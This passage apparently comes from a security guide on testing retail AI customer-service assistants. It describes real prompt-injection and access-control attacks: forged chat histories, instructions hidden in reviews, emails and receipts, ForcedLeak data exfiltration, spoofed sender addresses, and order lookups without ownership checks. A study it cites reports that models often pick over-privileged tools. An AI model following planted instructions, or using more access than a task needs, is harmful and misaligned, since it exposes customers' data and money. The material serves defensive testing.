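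The researchers told the affected suppliers in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The supplier of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its server by December. Another said some customers' workflows depended on being able to modify messages. It did not fix the flaw but added a warning to the log. The rest had done nothing by the time the paper appeared.

### The Eurostar chatbot

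The website chatbot of the train operator Eurostar was only partly protected against forged history. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners examined it in 2025. Eurostar hadn't commissioned the work, but it had a vulnerability disclosure programme for reports from outsiders.

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes four weaknesses in the chatbot. The browser sent the whole conversation to the server with every message. A guardrail checked each new message and, if it passed, added a cryptographic signature, a code that a customer can't forge without the server's secret key. But the server verified the signature only on the latest message, so Donald, who tested the chatbot, could send a harmless final message and rewrite the earlier ones, which went to the model unchecked. The second weakness was prompt injection, which Donald used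 after bypassing the guardrail to extract the model's name and the system prompt.

The remaining two were ordinary web flaws. The system prompt told the model to format its answers in HTML, the language of web pages, so that it could link to help articles. The chat window displayed this HTML without removing anything dangerous, so a reply could contain a script that the browser would run. In the demonstration this affected only the tester's own browser. The server also didn't verify conversation and message identifiers, which should have been long random values, and it accepted "1" and "hello". Donald didn't test whether an attacker could use another customer's identifier to plant a script in that customer's chat, where it might run in the customer's browser.

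No customer database was connected to the chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protects all data. Donald agreed that the injection didn't expose anyone else's data, but was more concerned about what would happen once the chatbot handled bookings or accounts. Critics dispute that most of the findings were vulnerabilities. One of them, mldangelo, who works on a tool for red teaming language models, makes this argument in *Eurostar chatbot analysis*.

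The two sides also argued over the reporting. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* dates the first report to 11 June 2025 and a reminder to 18 June, neither of which got an answer. After nearly a month, Pen Test Partners contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn and was told to use the disclosure programme, which it had already done. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced the programme and could find no record of the report.

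According to Pen Test Partners, a Eurostar security executive then suggested that the firm's continued efforts to draw attention to the issue could be seen as blackmail. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email. Eurostar told City AM that it encourages responsible disclosure, had promptly addressed issues from early testing, and uses outside ethical hackers.

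It is unclear how complete the repair was. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before it went public in December 2025, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue". A commissioned penetration test would normally include a retest to avoid this uncertainty.

### Fixing the history and retesting it

The simplest fix is to store the conversation on the server. The browser then sends only the new message and a conversation identifier. The server checks that the identifier belongs to the signed-in customer, loads the history from its own records, and labels the new text as user text. Customers can still type anything, but they can't choose the label or rewrite what the assistant said. Kaya and colleagues recommend this design, or the equivalent storage that some model suppliers offer.

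If the developers want to keep the history in the browser, the server can sign every message and reject any conversation in which a signature is missing or wrong. Eurostar's chatbot had the signatures but didn't check all of them. As well as the words, the signature should cover the role label, the conversation identifier and the message's position, because otherwise a customer could relabel a genuine message, copy one in from another conversation or change the order. Even then, a customer could delete the last few messages and resume from an earlier point, unless the server records how far the conversation has got. Storing the history on the server avoids these problems.

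For the retest, the tester starts with an ordinary conversation over several messages, to confirm that the assistant still remembers what Ann said earlier. A repair that broke the conversation history would also make every forgery fail. The tester then resends the exact request that worked before. The forged message should contain a new random string, different from the canaries planted in the orders and documents, so that the tester can search for it in the log of the model's input. The tester needs to check the log as well as the reply because the model might receive the forged message and happen to ignore it.

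After that come variations on the original forgery:

- change one word of a genuine assistant message
- change a label from user to system
- leave out the signature entirely, since some programs check a signature only if they find one
- move a signed message from Ben's conversation into Ann's
- use Ben's conversation identifier while signed in as Ann
- replace the identifier with an arbitrary word

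The server should either refuse each of these requests or discard the forged part and use its own record. In both cases, the attempt should appear in the log. The tester also repeats the requests through any other route to the assistant, such as the retailer's mobile app or an older version of the interface that is still running, because developers may have fixed only the route described in the report.

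A check in ordinary code should give the same answer each time, so a few attempts at each forgery are enough. The customer can still type the refund attacks into the chat box, and the model's answers vary, so the tester should run all four kinds again, several times each, and check the ledger after every attempt.

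## Hostile instructions hidden in reviews, emails and documents

The retailer's assistant also reads text from outside the chat, such as reviews on the help pages and delivery notes on orders. An attacker who can write in one of these places may be able to steer the model while someone else is using it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack and named it indirect prompt injection. Until then, most work on hostile prompts had assumed that the user typed them.

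### From a planted review to a changed address

Suppose Ann wants Ben's parcel. She posts a review on the help page about late deliveries. In it, she makes an ordinary remark about late parcels, then instructs the assistant to send the customer's order to a different address.

The shop's crawler, a program that regularly copies the site's pages, then picks up the review. It removes the HTML and cuts the text into passages. Other software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it in the search index. Ann's review is now in the same index as the retailer's delivery rules, and the index often doesn't record who wrote each passage.

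Days later, Ben asks why his parcel is late. The software turns his question into an embedding too, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the context. Ann's opening remark makes her review resemble the question, so the software is more likely to select it.

The model now has Ben's question and Ann's instruction in one sequence of tokens. If it follows the instruction, it writes a call to the address tool, and the application runs the call in Ben's session. Object-level authorisation doesn't block the call, because Ben is signed in and the order is his. The application should have asked Ben to confirm the new address first, on a page the model doesn't write.

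Greshake and colleagues tried such attacks on an application they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. To attack Bing Chat, they hid instructions in a part of a web page that browsers don't display, then opened the page with the assistant running beside it. The assistant followed the instructions. At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but similar text worked when it came from the page. In most cases the model kept following the planted text for the rest of the conversation.

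The planted text could be short. In one test, it contained an instruction to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but no method for doing so. Bing Chat asked the user, who was posing as a journalist, about plans for the next day, then about work, and then whether the user wrote under a pen name. Searching stored documents for detailed commands would therefore miss some attacks.

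In the researchers' own application, a hostile email made the assistant forward that email to people in the user's address book. Another attack saved part of its text in the assistant's long-term memory and took effect again after a reset, once the user asked about the earlier conversation. The attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less effective in larger programs. These demonstrations used 2023 models and included no success rates, so they are weak evidence of how often such an attack would work today.

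### Shops that had already let reviews in

Kaya and colleagues studied 17 chatbot plugins to measure how many shops were open to this attack. Fifteen of the plugins could copy text from the shop's website automatically. In local tests, all 15 took in text written by outsiders along with the shop's own, because their crawlers mostly removed the HTML and kept every visible word.

The researchers didn't want to plant anything on real websites, so they looked for reviews that chatbots had already taken in. They picked 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of the sites, and 36 displayed them on product pages. They asked the chatbots on those 36 sites why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 replied with details from the reviews.

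The 13 exposed shops make up 13% of all the shops, but more than a third of those with visible reviews. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. However, the 13 shops were not compromised, and the harm an attacker could do would depend on what each chatbot's tools allowed.

The risk also depends on where the plugin puts the retrieved text. Only one of the 15 plugins put it in the tool role, the lowest in the instruction hierarchy. Seven inserted it as system text, four as an assistant message, and three as a user message.

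To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a chatbot for a shop selling water bottles. A competitor posts a comment on a product page. The attack succeeds if the chatbot, when asked an innocent question about the product, searches the web for a rival brand and shows the links. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts, averaged across 11 commercial models. "Tagged" means that the plugin put labels around the retrieved text to mark it as data.

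| Where the plugin puts the retrieved text | Basic system prompt | Hardened system prompt | Hardened prompt, text tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant message | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| User message | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Tool result | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the comment nine times in ten when it was at the end of the system prompt, and one time in ten when it was in a tool result. Several smaller models ignored the comment in both places. Kaya and colleagues think larger models are more vulnerable to text in the system prompt because they are better at following instructions there. In a tool result, Gemini 2.5 Pro still followed the comment in two to five attempts out of ten, and in six to eight when the text was tagged. Even so, a developer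 should put retrieved text in the tool role.

A shop owner would have had trouble working out what had happened, because in 13 of the 15 plugins the dashboard showed the customer's question and the chatbot's answer but not the retrieved passage that had caused that answer.

### Keeping reviews out of the index

Kaya and colleagues also built a prototype defence, UGCBuster, that separates customers' text from the shop's before the page is indexed. Websites usually put reviews in their own section of a page's HTML, so UGCBuster groups text by its position in the HTML and uses a language model to look for signs of user content, such as usernames, dates, and questions with answers. It then finds the larger sections that contain the matching text and lists them for the developer, with samples and a confidence score. The developer can leave these sections out of the index or treat them more strictly.

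UGCBuster found the right sections on three pages from each of ten real shops, with one false identification, at a cost of about five cents a page. But the trial covered only 30 pages, and none of the reviews were written to fool the program. A language model does the sorting, so an attacker might be able to write a review that it mistakes for the shop's own text. Leaving out reviews also has a drawback, since customers may want to ask what other buyers thought.

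The researchers told the suppliers of two plugins about the risk from scraped text, but neither had acted by the time the paper appeared.

### When the reviewer and the model see different things

Some companies let an AI agent draft a refund or reply but require an employee to approve it. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, attacked this arrangement in work presented at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) describe the methods in *Hacking AI customer service agents*.

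An attacker can hide an instruction in an email because a message can contain two versions of its text, one in HTML and one plain. Mail programs usually display the HTML version, but the agent may read the plain one. The attacker writes a normal request for a password reset in the HTML version and a hostile instruction in the plain one, and no software compares the two. Alternatively, the attacker can put the instruction in the HTML version and make it transparent, so that it doesn't show on the screen.

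An attacker can also show the employee and the agent different images. An email can link to a picture on the attacker's server, which can distinguish a browser's request from an agent's. The server then sends the employee a green tick and the agent a picture containing instructions.

Careful reading doesn't protect an employee when the model receives text that the employee can't see. The employee can't rely on the agent's summary either, because the hostile text was in the model's context and may have influenced what it wrote. An employee can catch the attack only if the approval screen shows what the agent is about to do. Ordinary code should take the order number, amount and destination from the tool call and display them next to the shop's own record of the order. The screen should also show the exact text the model received.

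### Forged approvals in quoted text

The same email can also deceive both an employee and a model. When people reply, their mail program usually quotes the earlier message and marks each quoted line with a symbol. Some support systems turn these quoted lines into separate messages and label them with the name of the supposed sender.

In De Ceukelaire's example, the attacker sends an email that quotes a fake earlier reply from the company's support address approving a refund. The support system displays the quoted reply as a message from an operator, and the agent accepts it as internal approval and refunds $4,200. This resembles the forged conversation histories that some website plugins accepted, except that the attacker needs only an email program.

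A logged-in employee should enter each approval in the refund system, and the refund service should check for that entry. The support system should also build the conversation from its own record of sent mail. A tester can check both by sending an email that quotes an invented approval for a refund on Ann's order, then looking at the operator's screen and the test ledger.

Support systems that give each case its own email address have a related weakness if the case numbers are predictable. An attacker can send one message to a hundred of these addresses, and the system will add it to any open case whose number matches, without checking whether the sender has anything to do with the case.

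### User pages indexed as company policy

Many crawlers accept any page on the company's own domain. De Ceukelaire posted a forum comment mentioning a promotional code that didn't exist. The crawler indexed the comment, and when a customer asked about discounts, the agent offered the code and cited the comment as its source. To the operator, the citation looked like any other internal document. The comment contained a false statement but no command, so a filter that looks for instructions would have found nothing.

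Another attack used a profile page. Crawlers fetch some addresses on every run, including the one where a website normally keeps its sitemap, or list of pages. On some sites a user can register "sitemap" as a username and control the page at that address. De Ceukelaire did this and put instructions in the profile that took effect when a customer typed a certain phrase. To prevent both attacks, the crawler needs to record who wrote each piece of text, because the domain shows only who published it.

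De Ceukelaire's research, which also covered ways to impersonate a customer by email, earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends, so some companies took at least part of it seriously. The article is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how common they are, because it doesn't name the companies whose support agents were affected or give success rates, and it illustrates several attacks with an invented company.

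### ForcedLeak

Indirect injection can also reach a company's internal assistant, which usually has access to more data than the one on its website. In July 2025, researchers at Noma Security found a flaw that allowed this in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. They named it ForcedLeak, and Nytro (2025) reposted their report, *ForcedLeak*, on a security forum.

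The attack began with a public web form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets customers collect details from potential buyers, or leads, and store them directly in the customer database. The researchers needed room for several instructions, so they chose the description field, which accepted 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields accepted at most 80. They entered a list of questions, including what all the leads' email addresses were, and a request to end the reply with an image.

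The text had no effect until an employee used the agent. In the demonstration, the employee asked it to check this lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent retrieved the other leads' email addresses and put them in the image's URL. Loading the image sent the email addresses to the server named in that URL.

Salesforce had a defence against this last step. Its pages used a content security policy to restrict the browser to loading images from a list of trusted domains. But the registration of one listed domain had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. Because the domain was still on the list, the browser would load images from it.

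The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw's severity score was 9.4 out of 10. The employee made the attack easier, though, by telling the agent to answer the lead's questions. The demonstration doesn't show what would have happened if the employee had asked only for a summary.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began checking the agent's links against a list of trusted addresses. According to the company's alert, this protects data "after a successful prompt injection", so the fix stops data from leaving but doesn't prevent the injection. Willison defends this approach in general, arguing that the easiest part of such an attack to block is usually the attacker's way of sending data out.

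In April 2026, Capsule Security reported that it had extracted data through public forms again, this time from both Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and both companies issued patches (OECD, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI*, 2026). Text planted in the forms could override the system's instructions and send data to the attacker's server (CSO Online, *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks*, 2026).

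A newer Salesforce product removes web addresses from the agent's output unless an administrator has listed them, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. Somebody still has to maintain that list, so a tester should confirm that the company, or a supplier it trusts, still owns every domain on it.

### Text on a receipt

Some applications that read hostile text have no chat box. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a retailer whose customers request refunds by uploading a photo of their receipt. A model reads the image and checks for a record of the purchase. If everything matches, the application issues the refund automatically. Otherwise, it sends the request to an employee.

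Kroll's testers placed text over an image of an invoice, and the model immediately approved a refund instead of sending it for manual review. Kroll, which sells such tests, doesn't say how many attempts this took or how large the refund was. The company completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI components in 2025, and says its AI security tests frequently found prompt injection.

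The underlying fault was that the model could decide whether an employee saw the request. The model could instead extract only the order number, date and amount, and ordinary code could compare these with the purchase record and decide whether to pay. To test this, the tester uploads a receipt with a deliberate error, such as the wrong total, and confirms that it goes to an employee. The tester then uploads the same receipt with added text. If the second upload produces a refund in the test ledger, and repeating both uploads gives the same results, the added text must have caused the refund.

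### Testing each source in turn

The tester first lists every source of text the model reads, including the fields inside tool results. For each source, the tester notes who can write to it and who will be using the assistant when the model reads it. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | Who is using the assistant | How the tester plants text |
|---|---|---|---|
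| Help page | Retailer's staff | Any customer | Edits a page in staging |
| Review on a help page | Anyone with an account | Any customer | Submits the public form as Ann |
| Delivery note on an order | The customer who placed it | That customer, or an employee with an internal assistant | Fills in the note at checkout |
| Courier's message in an order lookup | The courier company | The customer expecting the parcel | Replaces the courier's reply in staging |

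The second column should be based on testing as well as on the developers' answers. Developers may say, for example, that only staff can write help pages, forgetting the reviews at the bottom. If the assistant has long-term memory, that belongs on the list too, since the OWASP AI Exchange names memory poisoning among the main threats to agents.

The tester then plants a harmless instruction in each source. A good one asks the model to join two halves of a word that appear in separate sentences. If the whole word appears in a reply, the model has probably followed the instruction. Asking the model to repeat a code word works less well, because a model that merely quotes the review would repeat it too. Each source needs its own word, so that the tester can tell which instruction the model followed.

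The tester also plants a second instruction, to look up a specific test order unrelated to the customer's question. The lookup doesn't change any data, and the call will appear in the log even if the reply doesn't mention it. Testing both kinds of instruction matters because a model might ignore requests about its wording but still follow one about its tools, or the other way round.

After the crawler's next run, the tester signs in as Ben and asks an innocent question about the subject of the planted text. The log of the model's input shows whether the text reached the model. If it didn't, the model has not been tested, and the tester should change the question or the opening of the planted text until the search finds it. If the text reached the model but the model ignored it, outsiders can still plant text in the source, and a different wording or a new model might give a different result.

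The tester should repeat the exercise with text that people can't see, such as transparent text on a web page or the plain-text version of an email, if the assistant accepts those formats. If an employee approves the agent's actions, the tester should also take a screenshot of the approval page and compare it with the logged input. Any instruction that appears in the log but not in the screenshot is a finding, even if the model ignored it.

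Finally, the tester deletes the planted text and asks Ben's question again. The search index has its own copy of the review, which may remain until the crawler's next run or longer. A shop that discovers a real attack would have the same problem, so the tester should report how long a deleted review continues to reach the model and how staff can remove it sooner.

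## Tools and APIs that can reach more than the customer may

If the assistant will look up anyone's order on request, a customer can see other people's orders without hiding instructions in a review. Whether the assistant does this depends on whose permissions each tool call uses and what the order system checks before returning an order.

### Whose authority a tool call uses

If every tool call uses the assistant's service account, the order system receives the same credentials whether Ann, Ben or a stranger is typing. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in databases. A tool logs in to a database once, and the database checks every later query against that login's permissions. If several tools share the login, each can do everything the login allows.

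The alternative is a delegated credential. When Ann signs in, the retailer's login service issues a token, a string that identifies her and lists what the assistant may do on her behalf. Many companies use OAuth for this, the standard behind the screens where users let one app use their account on another. The application attaches Ann's token to each call and keeps it out of the model's context so that the assistant can't reveal it. If the model requests Ben's order, the order system can use the token to identify the request as coming from Ann's session and refuse it. This only works if developers have written the order system to check that the order belongs to the customer identified by the token.

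Some older order systems accept only a service account. The application can then check that the order belongs to the session's customer before it runs the lookup. This works as long as every request goes through the check. A new tool that skips it has access to every order, and so does anyone who steals the account's credential.

A server can also identify the first user correctly and then fail to check the next. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, looked for this flaw in servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Some servers checked nothing, many checked once and reused the stored authorisation for later callers, and a smaller number checked each new caller. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, stored or reused authorisation. This matters less when one person runs a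 server on their own computer, but the retailer's tools serve thousands of people. A tester should therefore run a lookup as Ann, then immediately run one as Ben and one with no session, to see whether Ann's authorisation is still in use.

### Too many tools, too much access, too little confirmation

The retailer's assistant needs only four functions. A developer who connects a ready-made package for the order system may also give it tools that delete orders or export customer lists, and an attacker can try to trigger any of these extra tools.

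Models sometimes choose a more powerful tool than a task needs, even without an attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. All six tools could do the job, but three were more powerful than necessary. Six of the models used one of these three in more than 30% of tasks, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in fewer than 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. A tester can check for this by making the order lookup time out in staging and watching which tool the assistant tries next.

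Models choose over-privileged tools somewhat less often when they are told how much power each tool has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 tasks with this information in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* It reduced such choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. Tu and Tu (2026) trained a model to avoid using excess authority in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, and cut such uses by 6.99 points. Both papers present their methods as additions to enforced limits. Removing the spare tools is simpler for the retailer.

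A necessary tool can still have too much access. *MCP-38* (2026) gives the example of a Salesforce tool that can retrieve any record when its task involves only sales opportunities. It also describes how permissions build up because new features add them and nobody removes them when a feature is dropped. In Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness*, a tester tried repeatedly and failed to make a public chatbot break out of its instructions. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first 100 entries in a table. The tester accepted and received 100 rows of sensitive customer data, and the client took the chatbot offline the same day.

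Too little confirmation is a separate fault, because a planted review can still cause a change to the address on Ben's own order even when permissions are correct. The address service should refuse any change that Ben hasn't confirmed. To test this, the tester submits a change without confirmation, confirms one address but submits another, and tries to reuse an old confirmation.

### The permission matrix

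The tester can plan all this as a table of who may do what. Suppose visitors, customers and the retailer's support staff all use the assistant. An employee's "own" records are the orders in cases that employee is handling. For the help search, the records are pages, some of which only staff may read.

| Who asks, and for which record | Search help pages | Look up an order | Change an address | Issue a refund |
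|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor, own | Allow public pages | No order exists | No order exists | No order exists |
| Visitor, another's | Refuse staff pages | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Customer, own | Allow public pages | Allow | Allow once confirmed | Allow up to £50, if owed |
| Customer, another's | Refuse staff pages | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Employee, own case | Allow support team's pages | Allow | Allow once the customer confirms | Allow up to the employee's limit |
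| Employee, another's case | Refuse other departments' pages | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Three of the 24 cells are empty because a visitor has no orders, which leaves 21 tests. The retailer has to agree to the table before testing starts. For example, some shops let support staff open any order, and a tester who didn't know this would report that normal access as a finding.

The nine "allow" cells need testing too, in case a tool is broken. For the 12 "refuse" cells, the evidence of a failure is Ben's canary in a lookup result, a changed address in the order system, or an entry in the test ledger. An apology from the assistant doesn't show whether the tool carried out the request.

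The pattern of failures often indicates the cause. If a customer can look up, redirect and refund anybody's order, the tools probably share a credential and nobody wrote an ownership check. If only the refund tool fails the test, the developers probably wrote the check for the other tools and forgot this one. The tester should also compare the wording of refusals, because Ann can learn which order numbers are real if the system returns "not found" for an unused number and "not allowed" for Ben's order.

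### A chatbot that looked up any order number

The case of the shop chatbot that gave out other customers' details, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount from a November 2025 post by Sumit Shah, fails the "visitor, another's" lookup test. The shop's order numbers were a fixed set of letters followed by six digits. The chatbot copied the number from the message and passed it to a lookup function, which ran a database query of this form, with the question mark standing for the number:

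`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`

Nothing in the query refers to a customer. Shah went on from an email address to full street addresses, and then to the shipping details for several orders in one message. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend searching only among the records that the current user may access. At the retailer, the query would become:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`

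The model can supply the order number, but the server has to take the customer number from the session. If the model supplies both, Ben can ask it to use Ann's customer number. The asterisk is also worth changing because it returns every column, including any staff notes about the customer.

Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. It is much older than chatbots but still turned up in products for online shops in 2026. The security company Tenable (2026) reported that the chatbot Yuma AI Chat AI gave a customer's purchases and shipping address to anyone who supplied an order number or just an email address. The advisory lists no known solution. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19073* (2026) describes a plugin that connects shops to the Zendesk support system. Until version 2.2.3, the plugin gave a customer's order history and spending totals to anyone who knew the customer's email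 address.

### Why a rate limit is not enough

The chatbot in Shah's case also had no rate limit to slow down an attacker who wanted every order. Six digits give a million possible numbers, and trying them all at one request a second takes about 12 days. With a limit of ten requests an hour, it would take about 11 years.

An attacker can find many orders without spending eleven years trying every number. If the shop has used 200,000 of the million numbers, about one guess in five finds a real order, and ten guesses an hour expose about 48 orders a day. An attacker with 100 accounts, each under the same limit, could try the whole range in six weeks. If the limit counts messages and the assistant accepts 20 order numbers in each one, the attacker can make 20 times as many guesses.

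A rate limit won't stop a neighbour who has read the order number on Ben's parcel, because the neighbour needs only one request. Long random order numbers won't help either, because the shop prints them on labels and receipts. A rate limit is still worth having because it reduces the damage from abuse and gives staff time to notice it, but it doesn't control who can see the order.

### Testing the API without the model

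Most of the matrix is quicker to test without the chat box. The tester looks up an order as Ann, copies the tool call from the staging log, and sends it again with Ben's order number and Ann's session. The tester also tries an expired session and no session, then changes the other fields: a refund of £500, a negative refund, the same refund twice, a blank order number, or an added customer number that the server might accept. One or two attempts at each are enough. Values that contain database commands or internal addresses test for a different flaw, in the systems behind the tools.

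If the application checks the order's owner against the session, the tester should send these calls to the application as though the model had just written them. A call sent straight to the order system with the service account's credential bypasses that check and will succeed by design. That result shows how much a thief could do with the credential, but not whether Ann can reach Ben's order through the assistant.

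The tester then asks for Ben's order in the chat. If the assistant refuses but the direct call returns the order, the refusal came from the model. An instruction to refuse in the system prompt is not access control, because whether the model follows it depends on how the customer words the request.

Praetorian's *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* describes a chat application for signed-in users that had filters against prompt injection and a system prompt meant to protect sensitive information. Each request also contained an account number, and the server didn't check that it belonged to the user. Praetorian's testers tried account numbers 1 to 57, five times each, and got summaries of other people's conversations, including names and other personal details. The chatbot refused direct requests for the conversation history but complied when the testers asked it to analyse the conversations.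 Retrieving a canary planted in a second test account would have been firmer evidence that the summaries came from other users' data.

Attackers can sometimes get this access without going through the model. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx found the backend address of a large organisation's public assistant in the web page's code. The developers had left a debugging option on, so a malformed request returned an error page containing the administrator's username and password. The administrator could read every conversation, change the assistant's settings and see users' live access tokens. One of these tokens could be used to read profiles from a company directory with millions of employee accounts, which is far more access than a chat assistant normally needs.

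McDonald's recruitment chatbot had a similar weakness. According to SecurityWeek's *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications*, researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a test account that still had its default password and an API that didn't restrict access to applicants' chats. Communications of the ACM reports that they viewed only five records, which was enough to prove the flaw.

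### Customers who write by email or phone

All these checks depend on the server knowing who is asking. In the chat box, the session cookie identifies the customer. When a customer writes or phones instead, the assistant has to infer their identity from the message, and much of De Ceukelaire's research exploited the ways assistants do this.

The sender of an email can write anything in its From line. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire explain that some support agents looked up the account matching this line without verifying the sender. An attacker could put the victim's address in the From line and add a second address in the CC field. The agent then sent its reply, including the victim's data, to both addresses.

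Mail servers can check whether a message comes from the domain it names, but this fails if the authentication software and the agent read different addresses. De Ceukelaire sent a message with two From addresses. The authentication software checked the first address, which was the attacker's, and the agent looked up the second, which was the victim's. The agent then replied to the attacker.

Another attack used an email address that two programs interpreted differently. The email standard allows a comment in parentheses inside an address. Mail software ignores the comment, so the attacker could receive mail at the address and pass verification. The agent then pasted the whole address into a web request to the account system, which treated the comment as a second email address, the victim's, and returned the victim's profile. To prevent this, the application should look up the account once,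 when it verifies the customer, and use only that account number afterward.

Even a genuine email may not express its sender's wishes. In an attack De Ceukelaire describes, the attacker forges the shop's support address and emails a victim who is on holiday, with an instruction in the subject line. The victim's automatic reply repeats the subject and goes to the real support address. The reply passes every check on the sender because it comes from the victim's own mailbox.

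Some agents email a one-time code to the account holder before they change any details. A six-digit code is secure only if the system limits the number of guesses. In one case, adding a comment to the email address gave the attacker three more guesses, because the limiter treated it as a new address while the account system matched it to the same account. The extra guesses help only while the same code remains valid. Moving to the phone line can also restart the count if the phone system keeps its own, and phone systems may accept weaker proof of identity than a code. One accepted the last four digits of the customer's US Social Security number, which have only 10,000 possible values, and the researchers took over an account by trying them.

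The retailer should therefore count wrong guesses per account, across chat, email and phone, and issue a new code for every request. To test the count, the tester uses up the guesses for Ben's account in the chat, then tries again by email and by phone. For refunds and address changes, the email assistant could reply with a link to the sign-in page.

An assistant that reads the support mailbox may also see codes meant for the company. De Ceukelaire sent such an agent a message that appeared to come from a social network and told the agent what to do with the sender's next email. A password reset for the company's account on that network then triggered an email with a real code, which the agent sent to the attacker's server. The agent needed to read customers' emails, but nobody had blocked its access to the company's own login codes.

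### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Attackers can also target the supplier that stores the tokens. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that turns conversations on a company's website into sales leads in Salesforce. To do this, it held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to the law firm MWE's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

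Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens to export data from numerous companies between 8 and 18 August. They queried customer accounts, user lists, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the results for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen said Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

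Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens because they were valid, and they allowed far more than creating leads. Nobody had to deceive the chatbot, and Salesforce's own software had no flaw. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers also stole tokens for other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Narrower access limited the damage in at least one service, Google Workspace. The attackers read email in a few accounts there, all specifically connected to Drift, and the tokens gave no access to the companies' other mailboxes.

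Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began. The testers' list of what the retailer's chat supplier can access should therefore include every token it holds, what each token can read and change, and when it expires. The testers can then use a test token to request a type of record the chat product doesn't need. They should also revoke that token, measure how long it keeps working, and check what the log recorded. The Drift attackers deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs still showed what they had taken.

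### How common excess permission is

Ma and colleagues searched two public collections of MCP servers for those that work with SQL databases, and examined the code of 254. They compared the database permissions specified in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher level of access than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers specified complete control of the database, although 31 of those servers only read and added records. Forty-six servers contained working passwords or other login details. The permission figures describe what the programmers requested, and a careful company might have granted less.

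The researchers then gave a reporting tool an administrator's login and put hostile text in its context. The tool deleted a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database recorded the deletion as an ordinary, authorised command. Their remedy, MAP, runs on the same computer as the tool and sets its maximum permission level to read, write or administer. MAP blocks any query that exceeds this level before the query reaches the database. It adds 28 microseconds to each query and reduces median throughput by 13.6%. A read-only limit would stop the retailer's order lookup from deleting orders, but Ann could still use the lookup to read Ben's orders.

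In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 tool servers that anybody on the internet can reach. They could use the tools on 3,233 of them (40.55%) without logging in. Most of those they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which gave any caller access to more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers could fully test 119 of the servers that used OAuth for logins, and every one had at least one flaw.

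Counts like these go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 servers in a July 2026 scan, but 193 of them were missing three days later. None of the studies measured how many shops have an assistant that can reach more than the customer is allowed to.

### Permissions for a single task

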